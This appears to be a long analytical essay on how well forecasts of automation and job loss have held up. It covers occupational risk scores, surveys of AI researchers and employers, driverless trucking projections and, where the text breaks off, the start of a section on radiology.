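Arntz and colleagues attribute their lower figure to the variety of work within occupations. Coelli and Borland think most of the drop comes instead from the survey's use of only 39 broad occupational groups. A model that can't distinguish the occupations within a group gives them similar scores, even if some are easy to automate and others are hard.

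For example, suppose a group contains 100 invoice clerks, who all do identical work and score 0.95, and 100 client advisers, who all do identical work and score 0.35. With detailed occupation codes, half the group is at high risk. But if both occupations share a code and the survey questions don't capture how their work differs, the best prediction for everyone is the average, 0.65. The high-risk share then falls from 50 percent to zero, even though the work doesn't vary within either occupation.

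In practice the questions capture part of the difference, so the effect would be smaller. Coelli and Borland make the point in a footnote and cite their own unpublished paper on Australian jobs as evidence. They had used the Arntz method themselves in 2017 and got a figure of about 9 percent for Australia.

*Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017) compares its task-based estimate of 9 percent with an occupation-level estimate of 38 percent instead of 47, holding other things equal. If 38 percent is the right starting point, about a quarter of the gap between 47 and 9 does not come from the switch to tasks. An essay from the think tank Policy Network uses the same comparison and suggests that workers specialise in the parts of their occupation that are hard to automate.

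The method could still account for part of the remaining drop from 38 to 9. The equation predicts the average score of people who give similar answers, and averages are less extreme than the scores that go into them. The less information the survey contains about a job, the closer the job's predicted score will be to the middle of the scale and the less likely it is to reach 0.7.

Nedelkoska and Quintini fitted their model with much finer codes and still found only 14 percent. Although they changed other parts of the method too, their result suggests that coarse codes are not the whole explanation. In Stephany and Lorenz's Austrian experiment, a model with yes-or-no labels gave far more high-risk jobs than one with graded labels, which points to a third cause. The published evidence doesn't show exactly how much of the drop each of the three causes explains. Coelli and Borland are probably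 right that 9 percent is too low as a translation of the Oxford scores, but they haven't shown that variety within occupations is unimportant.

### Activities, waves and moving dates

The McKinsey Global Institute split work more finely in its 2017 estimates, dividing about 800 occupations into some 2,000 activities, such as greeting customers. Its researchers judged which of 18 abilities each activity needs and whether any technology had already demonstrated them. They found that machines could do about half of all work activities, which is a different measure from Frey and Osborne's 47 percent. If machines could do exactly half of every job, the McKinsey figure would be 50 percent, but no job would be fully automatable.

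Allowing for the time that adoption takes, the McKinsey researchers expected machines to take over half of the work activities people then did by about 2055, possibly 20 years earlier or later. In 2023, after generative AI had arrived, they moved the midpoint to 2045 and the range to 2030–2060. They also raised their estimate of the share of working time that existing technology could take over, from about half to between 60 and 70 percent.

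The 2023 forecast put the midpoint at 2045, ten years earlier than the 2017 forecast had. Most of the new range lies within the old one, which ran from 2035 to 2075, so the researchers had allowed for faster progress. But a forecast with a 40-year range is very hard to get wrong, and neither forecast is due yet.

In 2018 the consultancy PwC used the OECD survey for a forecast that covered 29 countries and described three waves of automation. It put the share of jobs at high risk at about 3 percent by the early 2020s, 20 percent by the late 2020s and 30 percent by the mid-2030s. The last figure is more than three times the 9 percent that Arntz and colleagues had obtained from the same survey, so detailed task data doesn't guarantee a low estimate.

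The date for PwC's first wave has passed, but employment data can't show whether the forecast was right. PwC's percentages describe what would be technically possible, and even if 3 percent of jobs had been lost, the loss would be hard to find among the much larger job losses of the pandemic. The forecast for the late 2020s will be a better test, because a fifth of all jobs is a large enough share to look for in trials and workplaces.

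### Employment in 21 countries

In the OECD paper *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, Georgieff and Milanez (2021) checked Nedelkoska and Quintini's scores against employment in 21 countries from 2012, when most of the survey took place, to 2019. Employment grew by 6 percent in high-risk occupations and by 18 percent in low-risk ones. Georgieff and Milanez found no support for a net loss of jobs at the country level.

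The accompanying policy brief, OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), gives the details needed to interpret those two percentages. Georgieff and Milanez ranked 38 occupational groups by the share of their jobs that scored above 70 percent and compared the top half with the bottom half. A group could therefore count as high-risk with only about 18 percent of its jobs above that threshold. Even in the riskiest group, food preparation assistants, the share was 50 percent.

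The growth rates are also simple averages that count small and large occupations equally. Finland's average was about -2 percent, although total employment there rose by 3.3 percent. When the OECD weighted occupations by size, employment had grown in all 21 countries, by 8.4 percent on average and by as much as 23.5 percent in Ireland. Some of this growth was recovery from the 2008 financial crisis.

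A few groups did shrink. The largest fall, 13.5 percent, was in a residual category of clerical workers, with smaller losses among craft and printing workers, metalworkers and skilled farm workers. But employment of food preparation assistants grew faster than that of any other group except computing professionals. Employment of assemblers, who had the third-highest risk, also grew faster than average.

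The OECD concluded that its risk estimates had been good predictors of employment growth across occupations. Employment did generally grow faster in the occupations rated safer, but the brief doesn't compare the estimates with a simpler forecast. The safer half consists largely of managers, professionals and technicians, and the riskier half of manual workers and clerks. A forecaster who only expected professional jobs to keep growing faster than manual ones might have done just as well.

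Job tenure fell by about a month over the seven years for every 10 points of additional risk, after adjusting for age. In 2012, 74 percent of workers with little education were in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 13 percent of the highly educated. The employment rate of people with little education nevertheless kept pace with that of other groups, largely because their share of the adult population fell by 4 percentage points, roughly in line with demand for their work.

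Countries whose jobs were at higher risk of automation in 2012 did not have slower employment growth afterwards, even when the OECD adjusted for differences in wealth, taxes and labour laws. Their output per hour tended to grow faster. This is consistent with machines making workers more productive and the extra sales paying for new jobs, although 21 countries are too few to establish it.

### Unemployment records

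Frank and colleagues tested the scores against their benefit records for 2010 to 2020, which can show job losses that are not visible in employment totals. Their measure, *unemployment risk*, is the chance that someone from a given occupation is receiving unemployment benefits in a given US state and month.

| Scores used | Share of variation in unemployment risk explained |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | 0.1% |
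| Arntz and colleagues | 10.7% |
| All scores combined | 29.1% |
| Education, skills, state, year and month, without scores | 57.9% |
| The same, with all scores | 76.2% |

The Arntz scores explained more of the variation in unemployment than any other single set, while the Oxford scores were almost useless for this purpose. Because an occupation's score stays the same all year and across the country, none of the sets could explain why unemployment is higher in January than in June, or higher in one state than in another. The 10.7 percent that the Arntz scores explained therefore probably understates how well they ranked occupations.

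The scores' lead may, however, reflect the pay, education and industry data that Arntz and colleagues included in their equation. People in low-paid jobs and seasonal industries lose work more often for many reasons, so the scores could track unemployment without measuring automation particularly well.

The combined result of 29.1 percent is a poor guide to how well the scores would have worked as a forecast. Frank and colleagues drew on eight sources, whose scores agreed so little that one typically explained about 7 percent of the variation in another. They then fitted the weight for each score to the unemployment data. The model also performed well on data they had held back, so the pattern is not just a product of overfitting, but nobody in 2013 or 2016 could have known those weights.

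Adding the scores to the other information raised the explained share by 18.3 percentage points. Frank and colleagues take this as a sign that technology has a substantial influence. That may be right, but the increase could also come from details about occupations that the scores contain and the other variables missed. The study also can't show that machines caused anyone to lose a job.

### Why a good ranking can give a bad total

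Suppose the scores rank occupations perfectly by how much labour machines will save. The number of jobs still depends on how much more customers buy. In this invented example, two occupations start with 100 jobs each:

| | Higher-risk occupation | Lower-risk occupation | Total jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour saved per unit of output | 40% | 10% | |
| Jobs if sales stay the same | 60 | 90 | 150 |
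| Growth in sales | 80% | 40% | |
| Jobs after that growth | 108 | 126 | 234 |

The higher-risk occupation does worse in both cases, so the ranking is right each time. But total employment falls by a quarter in the first case and rises by 17 percent in the second. The scores contain no information about sales, so they can't distinguish between the two cases.

*Artificial intelligence and employment* (Georgieff and Hyee, 2021) cites research showing that machines took over 98 percent of the tasks needed to weave cloth during the nineteenth century, while the number of weavers rose. Cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it. If those tasks had accounted for 98 percent of the labour, sales would have had to reach 50 times their old level to keep the same number of weavers employed.

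This can only happen while machines leave some of the work to people. A later OECD study, *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate* (2022), found that they still did in the occupations at highest risk, where only 18 to 27 percent of the required skills and abilities were highly automatable.

Automation can also reduce work without reducing the number of jobs. Georgieff and Hyee compared employment between 2012 and 2019 with a different measure, how much an occupation relies on abilities in which AI had made progress. They found no clear relationship overall. Among occupations that use computers heavily, those more exposed to AI gained jobs faster. Among occupations that use computers little, the more exposed ones tended to have slower growth in average working hours. A cleaner whose week is cut from 35 hours to 25 still counts as one employed person, so the lost hours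 don't appear in a count of jobs.

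## Surveys of AI researchers, technology experts and employers

Researchers can ask survey respondents for dates, which risk scores for jobs and tasks rarely include. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems. Ten years later, AI can do about as many of the tasks as the respondents expected, but their forecasts for mathematics were decades too late. In other surveys, technology experts and employers answered questions about jobs rather than AI's abilities. Their answers are much harder to score, partly because two of the deadlines fell during the pandemic.

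### How the 2016 survey produced its dates

Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. Respondents who answered questions about tasks, which the survey called milestones, each received four milestones at random. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to, so respondents did not have to predict whether any lab would try.

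Some respondents named the years by which the chance of success would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, while the others gave the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The published date for a milestone is the year in which the average curve reaches 50 percent.

The two kinds of question produced different curves, though they should have produced the same one. Researchers who named years typically gave a 90 percent chance that AI would be able to fold laundry as well as a clothing-shop employee by 2026, while those who gave percentages put the chance at 55 percent, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller set of results from the project that ran the survey. Grace and colleagues had no clear evidence about which kind of question produces better forecasts, so they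 averaged the two.

Wording had a far larger effect on the survey's most quoted result. Grace and colleagues asked most participants when unaided machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined answer gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years, or by about 2061. Another group first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. They then estimated when machines could do every occupation, and their combined answer was 122 years, or about 2138.

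Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better should be able to do every occupation too. Yet the median chance within 20 years was 10 percent for all tasks and 0.01 percent for all occupations. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) repeated the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and found the gap again. They suggest that thinking through particular jobs may change people's expectations, or that some respondents considered adoption even though they were told to consider only feasibility. Probably few respondents had a settled view of the date, so 2061 deserves much less weight than the forecasts for concrete tasks.

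### The score after seven years

Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, compared the 32 milestones with what labs had publicly achieved by February 2023. He judged that the labs had met ten, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine.

To calculate a Brier score, Levermore used the answers of the researchers who had named years and rounded each one down to the nearest stated probability. If they gave a milestone a 10 percent chance after three years and a 50 percent chance after ten, it counted as a 10 percent forecast. His judgements produce this table:

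| Forecast chance | Milestones | Met by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The average squared error is 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50 percent every time. Most of the error comes from the six milestones that labs met despite a forecast probability of 10 percent or less.

Levermore then tested whether the researchers' forecasts were systematically too early or too late. Multiplying every forecast time by 1.5, so that ten years became 15, gave a score of 0.27, and dividing by 1.5 gave 0.29. Both are worse than the actual score, so by 2023 there was no sign of a large bias in either direction. Randomly shuffling the forecasts among the milestones gave 0.31, which suggests that the researchers also had some idea of which tasks would come first.

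This was a modest success. Someone who gave each of the 32 milestones the same 28 percent chance, for an expected total of nine, would have scored 0.22. The researchers got the total about right, but their knowledge of individual tasks barely improved the score. This is partly because of Levermore's rounding, which he estimates made the score 5 to 10 percent worse than it should be.

The result also depends on debatable judgements. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, a forum discussion of the results, readers questioned whether AI had mastered the video game StarCraft. The best program had beaten 99.8 percent of players but not the champions, so Levermore changed his verdict to "not met". He also counted school essays as not met, partly because a teacher had marked two history essays by ChatGPT as below average. Counting school essays as met would raise the Brier score to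 0.24 and remove most of the researchers' advantage over always guessing 50 percent.

Other scorers reached different counts. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, counted essay writing as achieved and found that six milestones had come earlier than the researchers' even-odds dates and six had come later or were overdue. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, counted two milestones met by January 2022, compared with 3.9 expected. One of the two was beating professional testers at all Atari games, which Levermore and Alexander did not count as achieved.

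Zhang and colleagues also averaged the 2016 answers in a different way, which moved the date for a 50% chance of reaching the Atari milestone from early 2025 to late 2033. A survey's headline date can therefore depend on the averaging method as well as the answers.

### Where the milestones stand in December 2026

The ten-year forecasts came due in mid-2026. Adding up the probabilities that AI Impacts lists for that date gives an expected total of about 13 of the 32 milestones reached. Researchers who gave years instead of probabilities were more optimistic, and interpolating between their answers gives a total of roughly 18.

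There is good evidence that labs have met 14. The table's even-odds dates come from the researchers who named years, and the percentages come from the others. Most of the years in the last column are Alexander's.

| Milestone | Even odds by | Chance by mid-2026 | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 70% | 2019 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | 50% | 2020 (disputed) |
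| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 2020 | 50% | 2021 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 50% | 2021 |
| Recreate a filmed scene from another angle | 2026 | 50% | 2021 |
| Learn to sort very long lists of numbers | 2021 | 50% | 2022 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2026 | 65% | 2022 |
| Answer simple factual questions | 2021 | 50% | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 50% | 2022 |
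| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 40% | 2022 |
| Explain a machine's moves in a game | 2026 | 30% | 2022 |
| Write a good school history essay | 2023 | 25% | 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam maths contest | 2051 | 5% | 2026 at the latest |
| Prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2066 | 5% | 2026 (with some ambiguity) |

Nine of the 14 came at least four years before the dates by which forecasters had given them a 50 percent chance. The type of question again made a large difference to the essay forecasts. One group gave a 50 percent chance by 2023, while the other gave only a 25 percent chance by 2026.

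The largest errors are in mathematics. In January 2026 a forecaster writing for Planned Obsolescence predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). A few months later, after news that AI had proved dozens of theorems, the forecaster judged that the prediction had failed, though less clearly than it first seemed.

The 2016 milestone required AI to produce difficult proofs "routinely and autonomously" and also to come up with the theorems, so a strict judge could still decline to count it as met. But the researchers expected even difficult proofs alone to be decades away. The Putnam verdict is an inference from AI's ability to prove new research theorems. The contest is for undergraduates and its problems have known solutions, so a lab whose AI can prove such theorems could very probably match the best entrants within a year,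 which is all the survey's definition requires.

The other 18 milestones are less certain, but at least four are very probably feasible now: translating as well as an untrained bilingual person, reading aloud like a voice actor, recognising an object after seeing one picture of it, and imitating a particular singer. Counting them would bring the total to 18, the number the more optimistic researchers implied.

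Progress in robotics and games may have been slower than forecast. By 2023 labs had not met the milestones for folding laundry, assembling LEGO sets or winning a 5-kilometre race. They also had not beaten the best players of Angry Birds, although the researchers had given a win by 2022 a 90 percent chance. Levermore thinks this was mostly because no lab had seriously tried. The survey asked about feasibility, so a count of public achievements probably understates how many milestones labs could meet, especially in games.

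If only the 14 milestones in the table count as met, the ten-year percentages earn a Brier score of 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50 percent. The two mathematical milestones explain the whole shortfall, since the score would be 0.22 if labs had met neither. The researchers therefore seem to have expected progress much too late in mathematics and somewhat too late in language and programming, and they may have expected it too early in robotics. The total number of milestones they expected to be met was about right.

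These results provide little evidence about the longer-range dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on near-term questions as people who expected it later. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance that a machine would be able to drive a truck as well as a person by about 2027, a date that has not yet arrived.

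### How later surveys moved the dates

In late 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked a new group of researchers about 18 of the milestones, and the group gave earlier dates for 13. The expected date for an AI-written bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. Forty-nine of the original respondents also gave a new date for when machines would be better than people at every task. Their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, although a change of that size in such a small group could be due to chance.

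The 2022 survey did much worse than the 2016 one. It closed about three months before the release of ChatGPT, which, according to the judges whose verdicts Alexander reports, then met five milestones that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. Respondents also expected AI to win at poker in 2027, although a program had already beaten top professionals in 2019.

Alexander suspects that many researchers, whenever someone asks, give a comfortable number of years to mean "hard but not impossible" instead of working out a date. If so, the 2016 group was partly lucky that several tasks it placed six or seven years away were achieved on time.

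The changes between the surveys give this idea some support. The predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later between 2016 and 2022. It would have moved six years later if researchers always placed milestones the same number of years away, and not at all if they had firm calendar dates in mind and learned nothing new.

After ChatGPT, the long-range dates jumped forward:

| Survey | Machines better at every task | All occupations automatable |
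|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. The forecast dates for individual milestones moved earlier by only one year on average. When the researchers named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics. They expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem.

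Experts still disagree widely about such problems. In one 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only a 30 percent chance, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

### Forty-eight percent against fifty-two

Between November 2013 and January 2014, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technology experts whether AI and robots would "have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025". Of the 1,896 who answered, 48 percent said yes and 52 percent said no, according to Pew's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014).

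The deadline has passed, but nobody can count all the jobs that AI and robots have displaced or created. Total employment is only a rough check. US employers had 17 percent more people on their payrolls in 2025 than in 2013, which doesn't fit the mass unemployment that some respondents feared. The 52 percent were right on a loose reading, but their forecast can't be scored strictly, because employment could have grown for other reasons even if machines displaced more jobs than they created.

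Even a clear outcome would be weak evidence of how well the experts forecast as a group. If 48 percent is treated as a probability, its Brier score (lower is better) is 0.23 when the answer is no and 0.27 when it is yes. A forecast of 50 percent, which requires no survey, scores 0.25 either way. A panel that split 90 to 10 would have taken a real risk, scoring either 0.01 or 0.81.

The share of experts who answered yes does not measure how likely they thought the outcome was. If all 1,896 had put the chance at 49 percent, every one of them would have answered no. A 48–52 split could come from two groups that are each certain or from people who are guessing, and yes-or-no answers cannot distinguish the two. John Markoff, a *New York Times* science writer, complained that the form did not allow the answer "too hard to predict".

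Pew also warned that the results did not represent any wider group. It had invited more than 12,000 experts and interested members of the public, who chose whether to take part. When asked for their main area of interest, 19 percent of respondents described themselves as research scientists and 33 percent chose "other". Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of just over two percentage points, too large to distinguish 48 percent from an even split.

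The written answers are more useful because they show what the experts disagreed about. Vint Cerf of Google argued that technology had always created more jobs than it destroyed and that people would have to build and service the new machines, but Tom Standage of *The Economist* argued that earlier revolutions had been slower and had given workers more time to retrain. Others thought 12 years was too short for much to happen.

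Some of the written forecasts are also specific enough to check. Cerf expected internet search to become more like a dialogue by 2025, and chatbots have made that true for many people. Stowe Boyd of GigaOM Research, a technology analysis firm, predicted that teenagers would no longer deliver pizzas, but they still do.

### Experts and the public

Experts may be too close or too attached to their subject, so it is useful to compare them with outsiders. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked three groups which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation in the next two decades. These were the 70 occupations that the Oxford researchers had labelled by hand. The survey also asked when a computer could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

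| Group | People | Occupations at risk, average | Even odds of a machine that can do most professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 101 | 29.0 | 2065 |
| AI experts | 200 | 31.1 | 2061 |
| Non-experts | 473 | 36.5 | 2039 |

The experts were more cautious on both questions. Their lower counts are evidence against Coelli and Borland's suspicion that machine-learning specialists overrate their own field's effect. The counts also suggest that the Oxford group, which had labelled 37 of the 70 occupations as automatable, was more confident than most specialists. The median non-expert also chose 37, though these may not have been the same occupations.

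Walsh's non-experts were readers of an article on The Conversation about an AI that had beaten top poker players, so they were not a cross-section of the public. The article also described Frey and Osborne's study, then invited readers to take the survey. Most of the non-experts had a university degree, and the article may have made automation seem closer to them than it would have otherwise.

Walsh concluded that society might have more time to prepare than the public feared, and that researchers should dampen expectations about the speed of progress. That advice has since been weakened, because by 2023 the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues had moved their even-odds date to 2047, much of the way towards the non-experts' 2039, and for a more demanding standard than Walsh's. None of the even-odds dates has arrived yet, and the two-decade forecasts for occupations run until 2037.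 The non-experts may prove closer on when machine intelligence will arrive but still be wrong about which jobs it can do.

### Asking employers about their own staff

Employers should know more than AI researchers about their own hiring plans. For its 2016 report, the World Economic Forum surveyed executives at 371 companies, which employed more than 13 million people in nine industries (*The Future of Jobs and Skills*). Those employees made up about 0.7 percent of the 1.86 billion workers in the 15 economies the forecast covered. Since the companies were mostly large, we can learn little from the forecast about small firms and the self-employed.

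The net loss of 5.1 million jobs that the Forum forecast for 2015 to 2020 was also very small compared with normal changes in employment, at less than 0.06 percent of the workforce per year. Half a percent of employment growth in the 15 economies in a single year would add 9.3 million jobs, more than the predicted five-year loss.

Data from before the pandemic provide the best check. US employment rose every year from 2015 to 2019, and all 21 countries in the OECD's study had more people in work in 2019 than in 2012. For these countries, a forecast of continued growth would have been more accurate than the Forum's. But the total for all 15 economies depends heavily on China and India, where an ordinary revision to the statistics can exceed 5.1 million jobs. The Forum was therefore probably wrong about the direction of employment in rich countries, and its exact total cannot be checked.

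Job losses caused by lockdowns could make the Forum's forecast look right for the wrong reason at its 2020 deadline. US employers cut more than 20 million jobs in April 2020 alone, about four times the net loss that the Forum had predicted for 15 economies over five years. The Forum's 7.1 million gross losses also weren't all attributed to automation. Finextra's *Tech revolution to wipe out 7.1 million jobs over next five years* reported that they included losses from redundancy and the removal of middlemen.

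The details of the forecast are easier to judge than the total. The employers expected two-thirds of the gross losses to be in office and administrative work, according to China Daily (2016). That fits the slow growth of office jobs in the United States, though extending the existing trend would have produced the same forecast. The employers also expected healthcare to have the largest net losses of any industry, because of telemedicine, according to Gadgets 360's *Robots, New Working Ways to Cost 5 Million Jobs by 2020* (2016). In the United States, healthcare was instead one of the main sources of new jobs.

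For its 2018 report, the World Economic Forum surveyed 313 companies with more than 15 million workers. The companies expected a net gain in jobs by 2022 equal to about 5 percent of their staff. The Forum multiplied their answers by 76 to get a worldwide estimate, which also multiplied any errors. If the companies overestimated their new jobs by 100,000, the worldwide estimate of 133 million new jobs was too high by 7.6 million.

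US employers had more people on their payrolls at the end of 2022 than before the pandemic, so the Forum was right to expect growth there. A forecast that continued the existing trend would have been right too. The worldwide figures cannot be checked, because no statistical office counts how many jobs large companies lose to machines or how many new roles they add.

The Forum forecast opposite outcomes for two periods that overlapped by about two years. The reversal shows that neither total deserved much confidence. It doesn't show that employers had changed their minds, because the surveys covered different companies and the Forum scaled up the answers differently.

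The pandemic also makes it hard to know what the employers would otherwise have done. Some may have automated sooner because staff were ill or had to keep their distance, while others may have cancelled investments because they had lost customers. Even a complete count of the jobs machines displaced between 2020 and 2022 would therefore not show whether the companies had judged their own plans correctly.

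## Truck drivers, radiologists and call centre workers

The numbers of truck drivers, radiologists and call centre workers all grew between 2008 and 2019, although in the mid-2010s these were stock examples of jobs that software was expected to take soon. Employment totals and employer surveys rarely show why a job forecast was wrong. The reason is easier to find in a single occupation, where a researcher can check separately whether the machines work, whether anyone buys them and what happens to the staff.

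### When trucks were going to drive themselves

In October 2016 a truck hauled about 52,000 cans of beer 120 miles along a Colorado interstate, according to the Richmond Fed's *Robots for the Long Haul* (2017). Software drove the truck on the motorway while the driver sat elsewhere in the cab. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, reported in *Managing the Transition to Driverless Road Freight Transport* (2017) that traffic was light, the weather was good and police supervised the trip.

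The study also lists dated forecasts from carmakers, consultancies and researchers, including Ford, KPMG, PwC and a team led by Frisoni. Several of the dates have passed:

| Forecast | Date given | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford: mass-market cars with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Failed |
| Median of 220 conference experts: vehicles that need no driver on US freeways | 2020 | About five years late |
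| KPMG: 4% of new passenger cars can drive themselves in at least some conditions | 2025 | Failed |
| PwC: autonomous long-range driving at highway speed | 2020–2025 | Met at the end of the window, on a few routes |
| Frisoni and colleagues: fully independent driverless operation | Not before about 2035 | Too late, at least for limited areas |

Three-quarters of the conference experts had named a year between 2018 and 2024. The first regular driverless freight runs on a US interstate began in Texas in 2025, so most of the experts were too early, by seven years at most.

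Tesla's forecast failed because distance driven was the wrong measure of how close the technology was. In 2016 its chief executive wrote that worldwide approval of self-driving cars would take about 10 billion kilometres of driving, and that the company's cars were covering 5 million a day. At that pace they would reach the total in 2,000 days, which the International Transport Forum calculated would be late 2021. Tesla's cars have since driven much further than 10 billion kilometres without getting worldwide approval.

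### Three million jobs, or 300,000 a year, or 300,000 in all

The forecasts of lost driving jobs varied even more than the dates. In December 2016 a White House report estimated that automated vehicles could threaten 2.2 to 3.1 million US driving jobs. TOP500, a supercomputing news site, noted that others put the number at 4 or 5 million. The percentages below follow from the job numbers in a table that the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, published:

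| Occupation | Jobs, May 2015 | Share threatened |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck drivers | 1,678,280 | 80–100% |
| Self-employed drivers | 364,000 | 90–100% |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 180,960 | 60–100% |
| City and intercity bus drivers | 168,620 | 60–100% |
| School bus drivers | 505,560 | 30–40% |
| Delivery and light truck drivers | 826,510 | 20–60% |

The lower shares make sense for people who do more than drive. A delivery driver also carries parcels to the door, and a school bus driver supervises the children. But the report gave no definite timeline, as the truckers' news site CDLLife pointed out, so nobody can judge whether its forecast was right.

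Economists at Goldman Sachs expected trucking to lose about 300,000 driving jobs a year, starting in about 25 years, or the early 2040s, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Goldman Sachs economists predict that trucking will shed about 300,000 jobs*. FreightWaves, a trade publication, reported the 25-year delay. CBS News' *How Self-Driving Technology Could Cost Jobs* opened with a figure of tens of thousands of lost jobs a month and the remark that there might be nobody behind the wheel "in the near future".

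A later paper estimated that automation could replace 294,000 long-distance truck drivers over 25 years, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Self-Driving Technology Threatens Nearly 300,000 Trucking Jobs, Report Says*. Goldman Sachs expected slightly more losses than that in a single year, although its figure also covered bus and taxi drivers. Neither forecast can be judged until the 2040s.

The Center for Global Policy Solutions, another think tank, estimated that the country would lose more than four million jobs if it switched rapidly to autonomous vehicles. No rapid switch has happened, so the estimate remains untested.

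### A scenario for 2030

The International Transport Forum projected how far trucks would travel in Europe and the United States, and multiplied this distance by the number of drivers needed per million kilometres. In the US that number was 8.1, or one driver for about every 123,000 kilometres a year. Without driverless trucks, the two regions would need 6.4 million drivers in 2030. Each percentage point of driving that driverless trucks took over would cut that number by one percent.

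The result depends almost entirely on when driverless trucks start operating and how fast they spread, so the researchers wrote four scenarios. In one, the trucks are only ever used in ports and mines. In a cautious one, they start running on a few long-distance routes in 2030. In a third, governments allow them on all long-distance routes from 2028, and they are in use throughout those routes within three to five years. In the most disruptive one, companies run them on half of long-distance routes from 2021.

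In the last two scenarios, which produced the headline figures, between 3.4 and 4.4 million of the 6.4 million jobs would become redundant by 2030, leaving 0.9 to 1.3 million truck drivers in the United States. Fewer people would be displaced, just over two million, because fewer than 5.6 million were likely to want the jobs and some would be put off by the new trucks. The International Transport Forum said its scenarios were "not probabilistic forecasts". IRU, a road transport association, helped pay for the study, and its *Driverless trucks* (2017) announced that automated trucks could cut demand for drivers by 50 to 70 percent by 2030.

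The calculation also leaves out any growth in freight from lower prices. The researchers estimated that driverless trucks could cut operating costs by about 30 percent, and acknowledged that cheaper road freight might attract more customers and keep more drivers in work. They cited US banks, which installed 400,000 cash machines without reducing total employment in their branches, because branches became cheaper to run and the banks opened more of them. But the number of tellers has fallen by 38 percent since 2013, which suggests that higher demand can protect an occupation for decades and then stop doing so.

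### What happened on the road

There are more truck drivers than when the forecasts appeared. BLS counted 1.80 million heavy-truck drivers in 2008, 1.96 million in 2018 and 2.03 million in 2019, including the self-employed. In the employer survey, which excludes the self-employed, the number rose from 1.68 million in 2015 to just over two million in 2024.

Driverless trucks are too new to have affected these numbers. Aurora, which started the Texas runs, had covered 440,000 miles (about 708,000 kilometres) with its autonomous trucks by June 2026, according to *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026). At 123,000 kilometres per driver per year, that is less than six years' work for one person. Paxton writes that many start-ups in the industry had failed by the early 2020s, and sees "signs of life" only now. Aurora's rival Kodiak still had no driverless long-haul service in September.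 It had finished 93 percent of its safety case, the formal argument that the truck is safe enough to run alone, and aimed to start by the end of the year (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak*, 2026).

FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that the haulier Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500 trucks with Aurora's system, and that the factory that fits the system aims to raise its output to 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026. If the factory kept up that rate until the end of 2030 and each truck did the work of three drivers because it never has to rest, the trucks would replace about 12,000 drivers, or 0.6 percent of the US total. It is not yet 2030, but the two fast scenarios for that year would require faster growth than anyone in the industry is promising.

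Driverless taxis have got further. Waymo, Google's sister company, completed 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If a human driver manages 20 rides in a shift, that is the daily work of about 2,500 people. Many of the drivers who compete with Waymo are self-employed, so the employer survey would miss most of any job losses among them. The cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, which makes each paid ride more expensive.

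In November, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure, Fortune reported that month. The company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued city rides. This matters for trucking because the truck companies hope to make their money on freeways, where lane closures are common.

MIT researchers Leonard, Mindell and Stayton (2020) were more accurate than most earlier forecasters. They expected self-driving vehicles to roll out gradually, with a long lead time, and told policymakers to use that time to prepare for the disruption of millions of transport jobs. They had the advantage of writing in 2020, when several of the dates in the earlier forecasts were about to pass.

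### The advice to stop training radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that software would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. A paper in a leading radiology journal, quoted by BLS, also predicted that machine learning would become a powerful force in five to ten years, and added that "in a few years there may be no specialty called radiology."

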